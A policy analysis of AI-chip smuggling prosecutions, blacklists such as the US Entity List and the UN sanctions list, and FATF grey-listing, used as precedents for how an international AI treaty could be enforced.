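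In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department then charged Benlin Yuan, the chief executive of a Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, with conspiring to break export-control law. It also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

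The other American cases involve smaller sums. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that four people used a company with a real-estate name to buy chips for China. Dennis writes that the group exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips and that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. In the earlier Los Angeles case, ALX Solutions allegedly sent 21 shipments abroad in 20 months, often through Singapore or Malaysia, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories*. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the Justice Department alleges that the three tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them through Thailand.

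### What prosecutors have to prove

Sending a chip to China is an export crime only if the chip needed a licence at the time, was sent without one, and the defendant acted wilfully. American courts generally take "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he didn't know which regulation he was breaking. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving this knowledge, which is one reason it often settles with companies instead of referring the case to prosecutors.

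The need for a licence is usually the easiest point to prove, because a government engineer can explain how fast the chip is and which rule covers it. But the Houston case shows how a change of policy can complicate even this. On the day the department announced the case in December 2025, the Trump administration said it would allow some sales of H200s to China. The Wire China notes that many of the chips in the case were H200s.

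In June 2026 the Houston judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House papers on the new policy. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The department argued that the papers were privileged. On 15 June Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

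The new policy should not by itself excuse earlier exports. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a company accused of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, even though President Roosevelt had since lifted the embargo. A jury might still question why someone should go to prison for selling something the government now licenses. Courts in many European countries, however, give defendants the benefit of a milder law passed after the offence. An AI treaty whose compute threshold could rise, as Belfield's would, should specify whether a higher threshold excuses earlier training runs that exceeded the old one.

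The true destination is harder to establish. EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles case the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left. Prosecutors had to show that the sender meant them for China. A conspiracy charge helps because the crime is the agreement, together in some cases with a step towards carrying it out. Prosecutors don't have to trace the chips to China, and they can charge people whose shipments never got there. That is why the Houston figure includes attempted exports.

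The main dispute is usually over what the defendant knew. A freight company may carry hundreds of crates without asking what is inside, and even a seller with suspicions may not know that the buyer lied. Prosecutors therefore rely heavily on signs of concealment, because someone who prepares false records for an auditor has trouble claiming later that he thought the sale was legal. In the New York case, they cite encrypted messages about where in China the servers should go, surveillance footage of Sun and an accomplice preparing a warehouse for inspection, and false statements about who would use the equipment. Sun can now explain this evidence to the jury as a participant, though jurors may doubt him because he hopes for a shorter sentence.

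Prosecutors also use charges that depend less on export rules. Conspiracy to defraud the United States covers obstructing an agency's work by deceit, so prosecutors can charge people who conspire to lie to Commerce Department inspectors, even if they can't trace every server. Under an AI treaty, a false certificate for a large training run could similarly give prosecutors grounds for a charge.

### How the cases began

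The Houston case is the clearest example of a shipment leading investigators to a procurement network. In February 2025 BIS investigators seized a shipment of AI hardware in Atlanta because its shipping information was wrong, according to CyberScoop. Agents later visited a New Jersey warehouse that Gong's company managed, where an undercover agent saw staff relabelling Nvidia chips. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that the operation seized more than $50 million worth of chips.

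The New York case is weaker evidence for routine inspection. Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors now say that the machines on display were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. Some of the dummies allegedly reappeared that December, when the Commerce Department was about to inspect. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the investigation had lasted more than a year by December 2026, so officials were probably suspicious before that inspection. If the allegations are true, inspectors under an AI treaty should require a sample of the machines to run a test calculation, because counting machines and reading serial numbers would not be enough.

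Even a successful investigation can be slow compared with AI development. At the price used earlier, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. Agents made the first arrests in the New York case ten months after the spring 2025 shipments. The comparison is rough because the servers allegedly held newer and more expensive chips, but the buyers probably had time to train a large model before anyone went to court.

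### Evidence a court won't hear

EconoTimes reports one decision to exclude key evidence across five of the American cases, but does not name the case or explain the decision. American courts most often exclude evidence because investigators searched without a valid warrant or questioned a suspect without telling him his rights. Prosecutors can continue without the evidence, and sometimes appeal first. Whether they can still win depends on what the excluded evidence would have proved. If a judge excluded a suspect's phone, customs records and invoices could still show where the chips went, but the phone might have held the only messages showing that he knew their real destination.

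A treaty could create similar problems if inspectors had one set of powers and police another. An administrative warrant, which requires no evidence of a crime, is less suitable once inspectors are looking for proof to use against a suspect. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), the Supreme Court excluded most of the evidence that arson investigators found after entering a burned house without a warrant or consent. The national authority would need a clear rule for when its inspectors must stop and call the police. Without one, a developer caught during a routine inspection might escape conviction.

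American courts can often admit evidence from abroad more easily than evidence gathered at home. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use documents that American agents had found without a warrant in a Mexican man's homes in Mexico, because the Fourth Amendment did not protect him there. Treaty parties could help by agreeing on a common format for data-centre records and on who must testify that they are genuine. Otherwise, prosecutors could have accurate logs from another country and still be unable to show them to a jury.

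### Defendants who stay abroad

The United States describes both Chang and Shao as fugitives. EconoTimes reports that Chang lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not normally hand over its own citizens. Sun is also Taiwanese, but agents could arrest him because he was in California. Whether an accused broker faces trial may therefore depend more on where he travels than on his role in the scheme.

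Some suspects avoid trial by staying in countries that will not extradite them. In 2014, the United States charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee, with using front companies to evade sanctions while supplying Iran's missile programme. It offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but more than a decade later he has not appeared in an American court. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens.

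Arresting a suspect in a third country can harm that country's interests. In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about the company's business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later. In 2020 a Canadian judge rejected Meng's argument that her conduct would not have been a crime in Canada because Canada did not have the same sanctions. The judge reasoned that the alleged offence was fraud, a crime in both countries. Meng went home in September 2021 after agreeing to a deferred prosecution, and China released the two Canadians the same day.

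The charges in the chip cases could meet similar objections. Few countries share America's rules on AI chips, but most punish fraud and false customs declarations. Canada's decision in the Meng case suggests that prosecutors can sometimes avoid this problem by charging defendants with fraud instead of export violations. A treaty requiring countries to adopt matching offences would remove much of the problem, but it would not persuade a government to surrender an executive who had been working for it.

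Local prosecution is another way to reach suspects who cannot be extradited. In Taiwan's Keelung indictment, prosecutors charged nine people over servers that allegedly went to China. Taiwan has its own reasons to restrict technology exports to China, so its cooperation is not evidence that a less friendly government would prosecute its own citizens. Asset freezes can also put pressure on people abroad. EconoTimes reports that two of Sun's accounts at Taishin, a Taiwanese bank, are frozen.

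### What share of smuggling is caught?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The most careful public estimate for 2024 comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China that year, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide partly because they relied on press reports and sellers' claims. At the 2025 price of an H100, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.4 billion.

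Dennis adds up the New York, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa cases and gets about $974 million. The total mixes servers, attempted exports and payments, but it indicates the rough scale of these cases.

| How much was diverted or charged | Share of smuggling at $4.4 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $974 million, if it all belonged to one year | 22% |
| $974 million, spread over two years | 11% |
| About $3 billion over two years, if every server in the New York case went to China | 34% |

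The middle row is probably the most realistic, because the New York allegations alone span 2024 and 2025. But if the flow were 300,000 chips a year, the share in that row would fall to about 5 per cent. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that April. The $510 million in the New York indictment falls within those months, so either one network supplied about half of the total the newspaper found, or the true total was much higher.

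These percentages measure the share of smuggling that leads to charges, not the share that the authorities stop. The $50 million seized in the Houston operation is about 1 per cent of the total if a year's smuggling is worth $4.4 billion. Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but they do not recover the computing power already delivered. If the allegations are true, most of the chips in these cases are in China and still working.

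BIS has few people to police exports of everything from chips to aircraft parts. It has fewer than 200 criminal investigators, and in 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations help, as they did in the Houston case. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. Its annual budget is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks. More money would probably produce more cases, particularly if BIS spent it on inspectors in the transit countries.

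Obstruction by officials may constrain prosecutions, as well as money. In December 2026 CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cited insiders who accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing smuggling investigations, and reported that investigators had turned to the FBI. Separately, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Jeffrey Kessler, an undersecretary at the Commerce Department, of helping Nvidia get round the controls. The department denies Mast's allegations, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026). No court has tested either accusation. If they are even partly right, the number of prosecutions reflects what officials wanted to find as much as the amount of smuggling.

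A treaty could reduce that risk by giving other parties a right to ask what happened to a lead they supplied. Each government would still decide whether to prosecute, but it would have to explain itself if it repeatedly dropped cases against its own companies.

### A training run leaves less behind

The approach used in the chip cases would apply almost unchanged to a treaty's hardware controls. Someone who diverted chips from a registered data centre would still need a buyer, a carrier and a false document. Under a treaty, the country where the chips arrived would also have promised to look for them, a promise China has not made under the American controls.

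Unlicensed training is harder to prove because nothing has to cross a border. Suppose investigators find a cluster of 29,000 chips that ran for 100 days, which is just enough for 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. The developer has deleted its logs and says the chips spent a tenth of their time answering customers' questions. If so, the run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and was legal. Electricity bills would probably not show whether the developer is telling the truth. The finished model might help, since experts can estimate a run's size from the model's parameter count and the amount of training data, but an estimate that is off by 20 per cent would not be enough for a conviction.

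The law should therefore require developers to keep detailed logs of large runs and to store a copy with the cloud provider or the national authority, where the developer can't delete it. Destroying the logs should itself be a crime. Prosecutors in the example above would then have a straightforward case even if they never established the exact number of operations.

Prosecutors would also have more potential witnesses. A smuggling network can consist of a few people who all face prison if one talks, whereas a frontier training run has many staff, most of whom have good prospects elsewhere and little reason to lie for their employer. Some would know that the run had no licence. The whistleblower protections in Scher and colleagues' draft could help prosecutors more than another team of customs officers would. The number of potential witnesses will shrink as AI agents take over more of the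 technical work, and a developer may eventually need only a few trusted people to carry out a large run.

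## What does blacklisting a firm achieve?

A government can blacklist a foreign company without the two things a prosecutor needs, evidence of a crime and a defendant within reach. The best-known blacklist in the chip trade is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies, institutions and people that nobody may supply with controlled American items without a licence. Like the other chip controls, it carries out American policy and doesn't enforce a treaty.

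### How a company gets on the Entity List

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. Under the test in BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A prosecutor would have to prove much more, and could not charge anyone for what they might do later. The company gets no hearing beforehand and usually learns of the decision when BIS publishes it.

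Getting off the list is harder than getting on it. The committee adds a name by majority vote, which means three votes when all five departments vote. It removes a name only if every member agrees, so any one department can block a removal.

A listed company can ask for removal in writing, which BIS estimates takes about 15 hours of work. Having an American parent company probably helps. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor, over components in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reports that BIS let Arrow resume normal business ten days after the company took action, and that one Chinese entity came off the list that November.

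Most recent entries on the list cover every item subject to American export rules, including ordinary software and spare parts, and officials refuse licences by default. But a listing does not always cut a firm off from its suppliers. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei, a listed company, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, which was also listed. The suppliers may not have shipped everything the licences allowed.

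The Entity List does not stop Americans from buying a listed company's products or freeze its bank accounts. But banks and suppliers often go further than the law requires. In October 2024 BIS warned banks that they could break export law by financing a sale they knew was illegal, and recommended that they check customers against its lists. A bank may find it cheaper to drop a listed customer than to examine each payment.

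### AI companies on the list

The table gives the main reasons for some recent AI-related listings. Its sources are rules that BIS published in January and September 2025 and press reports, including Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

| Date | Listed | Business | Main reason given |
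|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Zhipu and affiliates | AI developer | AI research that helps China's military modernise |
| January 2025 | Sophgo and affiliates | Chip designer | Chips for weapons and surveillance; risk of diversion to Huawei |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research institute | AI models and advanced chips for defence |
| March 2025 | Nettrix, Suma and others | Server makers | Work on supercomputers; manufacturing for Sugon, which was already listed |
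| September 2025 | Fudan Microelectronics units | Chip designer | Acquiring American items for military modernisation |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other companies | Mainly rented computing | Significant risk of diverting AI chips |

BIS listed these organisations because of whom they worked for or where chips might end up. It did not list any of them for training a model that was too capable, which would be an obvious reason to list a firm under an AI treaty.

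The Megaspeed case shows how little the government has to establish to blacklist a firm. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List without stating in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Prosecutors were more specific two weeks later in their charges against Shuwei Shao. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

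Even with that low standard, the listing came late. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Nvidia put the company on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Resellers and other suppliers had no public listing to act on for another 17 months.

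These were the first additions since October 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). In 2025 the committee approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing, but the Trump administration did not list them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Reuters (cited in Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Philip Luck, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the gap in additions the longest in more than a decade (cited in Qi, 2026, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*). Because the decision leaked, the companies have time to stockpile chips before any listing takes effect.

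### Other blacklists

Different blacklists cut their targets off from different things. Americans must freeze the assets of any company on the US Treasury's main sanctions list and stop almost all dealings with it, and many foreign banks follow because they need access to dollars. The UN Security Council's list of people and groups linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda has the widest legal force, because every UN member must freeze their assets, bar them from travelling and deny them arms.

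The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is legally much narrower and mainly affects defence contracts. *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026) reports that it now includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. But *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that listed companies also worry about their reputations and tougher sanctions later.

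China runs two comparable lists. In April 2025 it put 11 American companies on its unreliable entity list, which barred them from trading with China and making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Its export control list stops sales of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to the companies on it. In June 2026 China added 10 American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, in response to the Pentagon's latest additions to its own list. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that nobody in any country may pass Chinese dual-use goods to them. This rule applies to goods after they leave China, much like the American rules that China objects to.

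| List | Who decides | What it restricts | Usual way off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Committee of departments, by majority | Supply of American-controlled items | Unanimous committee vote |
| US Treasury sanctions list | Treasury | Assets and almost all dealings with Americans | Petition to the Treasury, or a court case |
| UN Islamic State and al-Qaeda list | Security Council committee, by consensus | Assets, travel and arms, in every country | Request to an independent ombudsperson |
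| Pentagon list | Defense Department | Mainly defence contracts | Request to the department, or a court case |
| China's unreliable entity list | Body led by the commerce ministry | Trade with China and new investment there | Request to that body |
| China's export control list | Commerce ministry | Chinese dual-use goods | Request to the ministry |

The UN list is the only one of these that several governments run jointly. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a listing. For about ten years, until May 2019, China blocked the listing of Masood Azhar, the founder of a Pakistani militant group.

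### Subsidiaries and successors

A blacklisted company can keep buying through an unlisted one. BIS listed Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, in March 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. According to a 2024 *New York Times* investigation, former Sugon executives founded Nettrix about six months after BIS listed Sugon in 2019, and Nettrix soon became a large maker of AI servers. BIS took more than five years to list Nettrix.

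BIS tried to solve part of this problem with its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the rule automatically covers any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a Malaysian data-centre operator and another owned 25 per cent, the operator would need a licence for the same items as its owners. This would apply even if BIS didn't know about the operator, and the exporter would have to check who owned it.

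Kharon, a company that sells data for such checks, estimated that a 50 per cent rule could cover thousands of companies in nearly 100 jurisdictions, but BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. Both estimates could be right if most of the affiliates buy little from America, or if exporters would rather drop a customer than apply for a licence that officials will probably refuse.

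The 50 per cent threshold is easy to understand but easy to avoid. A listed owner with 51 per cent of a subsidiary can sell 2 per cent to a friendly investor and fall below it. Nettrix might have escaped too, since it was tied to Sugon mainly through its founders. BIS sometimes lists addresses instead, so that a new shell company at a listed address would still be subject to the restrictions. Its October 2025 *Additions to the Entity List* included three. However, a firm can easily change its address, and an innocent tenant may share a listed one.

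BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, which suspended new controls on rare earths in return. The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but BIS extended the suspension into January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. China then extended two of its own suspensions for another two months, one of unreliable entity list measures against certain American companies and the other of export controls on 16 companies, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

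Both governments are therefore using their lists partly as bargaining leverage. This may be sensible in trade talks, but it weakens the message to companies. A chip exporter can't tell whether a customer is off limits because it is dangerous or because the talks are going badly. And if a government can remove a company from its list in exchange for concessions, the company has more reason to lobby for a deal than to change its behaviour.

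### What happens to listed companies

The best study of how blacklisting affects suppliers is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and three colleagues. They matched US export restrictions on Chinese companies with data on who supplies whom. Affected American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls did not target. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what the market's movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

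The share losses reflect what investors expected, which may have been too pessimistic. The study also provides little evidence about the benefit to US security. But it is good evidence that a blacklist affects more companies than it names, and that the country imposing it pays part of the cost.

There is less evidence on the listed companies themselves, partly because many publish no accounts. Huawei, which BIS listed in May 2019, does, and the table uses figures from its annual reports.

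| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research spending (billion yuan) | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 101.5 | 14% |
| 2019 | 859 | 131.7 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891 | 141.9 | 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 142.7 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642 | 161.5 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704 | 164.7 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862 | 179.7 | 21% |

Huawei's revenue rose by 19 per cent in 2019, the year of its listing. It fell by 29 per cent in 2021, after the 2020 foreign direct product rule stopped TSMC from making its chips. Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor, its budget phone brand, but Huawei sold it because of the supply problems. Listing alone seems to have hurt the company much less than losing its foreign chip supply. A treaty list that one major chip-making country ignored might achieve as little as the 2019 listing.

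Huawei also kept spending on research while its revenue fell sharply. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue was back above the 2019 level. Huawei might have spent as much on research without the listing, because its research budget was already growing quickly and the Chinese government was subsidising chip development. But the restrictions gave Huawei and its Chinese customers a strong reason to buy domestic parts they had considered inferior. SMIC benefited too. Its revenue roughly doubled between 2020, when BIS listed it, and 2024, helped by the generous licensing described earlier.

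Zhipu is closer to the kind of company an AI treaty would concern. A year after it was blacklisted, it raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange and released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. The blacklisting may have slowed Zhipu down, since Huawei's chips were weaker than Nvidia's best, but it did not stop the company from raising money or training models, and Zhipu's domestic customers and investors had no duty to avoid it.

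### The right to answer

In October 2001 the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a UN Security Council committee had listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. Nobody had shown him the evidence, and no court could review the UN's decision. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The court ruled that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Security Council decision, and gave the authorities three months to fix the problem.

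The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze. He won again in 2013. The court said at least one reason for a listing must be specific enough to answer and be supported by evidence. Some of the allegations against Kadi were too vague, and the authorities had produced no evidence for the rest. The UN had taken him off its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him.

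Cases like Kadi's pushed the Security Council to improve its procedure. In 2009 it created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council. One government can therefore no longer keep a person on the list just by refusing to agree to removal.

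Chinese companies have had mixed results challenging blacklistings in American courts, and much depends on the list. Judges can review the Pentagon's list under ordinary administrative law. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi after the Pentagon relied partly on an award that the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list that May. More recent challenges have been less successful. In 2025 another judge upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes sensors for self-driving cars, and the drone maker DJI, though he rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments about DJI. When the Pentagon expanded the list in June 2026, some of the new companies threatened legal action, according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026).

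The Entity List is much harder to challenge because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A company has to show that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Esquel, a Hong Kong clothing group, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers by listing one of the group's subsidiaries in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this argument was unlikely to succeed. Foreign companies without property or a presence in the United States also have trouble claiming constitutional rights there.

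Governments have a reasonable argument for withholding some evidence, since disclosing how they traced a shipment could warn other smugglers. But they can tell a company that it is accused of sending 2,000 servers to Shenzhen in March without revealing which informant reported it. The company needs that detail to respond, because an allegation that it poses a "significant risk" is too vague to answer.

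### A list run under a treaty

A treaty body could list companies that trained forbidden models, diverted chips or refused inspection, and require members to stop supplying them. The hardest question is who votes on which companies to list. If the United States and China each had a veto, as they would over training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft, the body would probably never list either country's major developers. Without a veto, both countries might refuse to join. A possible compromise would let the treaty's technical staff propose names and an independent panel decide, with governments able to overrule the panel only by a large majority. A company's home government could give evidence but would not vote.

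The World Bank's system for barring contractors is a useful model. When the bank suspects a contractor of fraud or corruption, an official reviews the evidence and the company can reply. If the company contests the proposed penalty, a separate board of outside experts decides whether it is "more likely than not" that the misconduct occurred. Many companies can return after a fixed period if they have improved their controls. Under a 2010 agreement, four other development banks normally also exclude companies that the World Bank bars for more than a year. This is possible because all five banks had already accepted common standards.

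An AI list would have to work faster. The training run described earlier takes 100 days, so a panel that needed six months to hear a case would decide after the run had finished. The panel could instead impose a temporary listing within days if it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. It would tell the company the main allegations immediately, and the listing would lapse after perhaps 60 days unless the panel found the violation more likely than not. A lawyer with security clearance could test secret evidence on the company's behalf, which would protect the company less than open disclosure but more than the process Kadi got.

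Full listings should expire after two years unless the panel renews them. Officials who want to keep a company listed would then have to make their case again, whereas under the American system one department can keep it listed by doing nothing. An independent reviewer should also be able to order early removal.

The panel should be able to blacklist a firm's subsidiaries and successors. It could presume that a company belongs on the list if a listed firm owns 50 per cent of it, and could add other companies that shared managers, staff or equipment with a listed firm. That would cover a case like Nettrix. Innocent affiliates would need a quick way to get off the list, particularly if they had only bought a listed firm's second-hand equipment or hired its former employees.

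All members should have to apply the list, at least to advanced chips and large rentals of compute. One member that kept selling could undo much of the list's effect, as Huawei's revenue in 2019 suggests. The duty should not extend to wages, food, medicine or ordinary office supplies, because a limited restriction is easier to defend in court and less likely to harm people who had no part in the violation. BIS already threatened, in its November 2026 rule on data centres, to list foreigners who take part in evasion in countries that tolerate it.

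Companies could still challenge a mandatory list in national courts, so fair procedure would also make the list easier to enforce. If a German court found that a company had never had a fair chance to answer the case against it, Germany might have to resume supplies while other members still refused. The treaty could require the panel to rehear such a case within weeks, but it could not make the court wait for the result.

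## How does the Financial Action Task Force put pressure on countries?

Blacklisting a firm achieves less if its home country shelters it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, puts pressure on countries by publicly listing those that fall short of its standards. These standards are meant to counter money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The FATF is the closest precedent for dealing with an AI haven, a country whose weak law or enforcement lets firms avoid an international rule.

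The G7 governments founded FATF in 1989 without a treaty. Its 40 members include the United States, China and the European Commission. FATF's 40 Recommendations ask governments, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to ensure that banks know their customers and that investigators can find out who really owns a company. The Recommendations are not legally binding, and FATF can't fine a government or close a bank. Still, more than 200 countries and territories have committed to these standards, most through one of nine regional bodies that work with FATF. In 2005 the UN Security Council urged every UN member to apply them.

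### From evaluation to blacklist

Experts from other countries evaluate each country every few years. Under the procedures in FATF (2024), they grade the country's laws separately from its results. For "technical compliance", they check whether the country has the laws and institutions that each Recommendation calls for. For "effectiveness", they judge 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and courts confiscate the proceeds. A country that has the required laws but doesn't use them would do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

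FATF refers a country for closer review if it receives any of these results:

- one of the two lowest grades on at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations;
- one of the two lowest grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious payments;
- a low or moderate grade on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two low grades;
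- a low grade on at least six outcomes.

A member with specific evidence of a serious problem can also nominate a country for review. The Task Force also reviews countries that refuse to take part in evaluations or to publish the results on time.

FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in cash and bank deposits. A country under review normally has a year to fix the main problems. If it doesn't, a regional group of experts works with the government on an action plan that sets a deadline for each task. Once the government has committed to the plan at a high political level, FATF adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list.

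The country then reports its progress at FATF's meetings, which take place every February, June and October. When it has finished the plan, at least five experts visit, normally for two days, to check that the reforms are working and that the government means to keep them. If the visit goes well, FATF removes the country from the list.

A government that refuses to commit to a plan, or falls too far behind on it, risks being put on the black list. FATF first calls on other countries to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which can mean asking where a customer's money came from and watching the account more closely. If that doesn't work, FATF can call on those countries to take countermeasures, such as refusing to let the blacklisted country's banks open branches there.

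FATF decides by consensus whether to add a country to its lists or remove it (FATF, 2025). Its procedures limit how far one government can protect an ally. If the regional experts agree on a proposal, for instance that a country has made too little progress, it stands unless all members agree to change it. But if the experts are divided, nothing changes until all members agree, and FATF can't issue a new public statement without consensus. A determined ally may therefore be able to delay a blacklisting.

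### Monaco's four years

In December 2022 MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, adopted a critical evaluation of Monaco, a small state whose economy depends heavily on wealthy foreigners. Monaco did not fix enough of the problems in the year that followed, and FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024.

The action plan required Monaco to ask other countries more often for help in seizing criminal assets, hire more staff for the office that analyses suspicious payments, and give judges and prosecutors more resources. Monaco had done all this by October 2025, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025). It still had to impose tougher sanctions on firms that broke the rules, get suspicious payments reported faster, and punish money launderers severely enough to deter others.

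In June 2026, FATF found that Monaco had substantially completed the plan and that a visit was justified (FATF, 2026). The visit went well, and FATF removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October 2026, after 28 months (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

FATF's statements also influence the European Commission's separate list of high-risk countries, according to the Irish government's website gov.ie. The Commission added Monaco to that list in June 2025. Once the decision took effect, French banks had to make extra checks on customers in Monaco, although FATF had never asked for them. Leaving FATF's list does not automatically take a country off the EU's.

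### Who is on the lists

FATF (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list in June 2026 and removed Algeria and Namibia, leaving the 22 jurisdictions in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). At its October meeting, FATF also removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which reports a US Treasury notice, mentions no additions. The table gives the year each grey-listed country committed itself to FATF, or the year FATF's current call for action against a blacklisted country began.

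| List | Countries | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Syria, Yemen (2010); Haiti, South Sudan (2021); Cameroon, Vietnam (2023); Angola, Kenya, Lebanon, Venezuela (2024); Bolivia, British Virgin Islands, Laos, Nepal (2025); Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea (2026) | Consider the listing when assessing risk |
| Black | Myanmar (2022) | Enhanced due diligence |
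| Black | North Korea (2011), Iran (2020) | Countermeasures |

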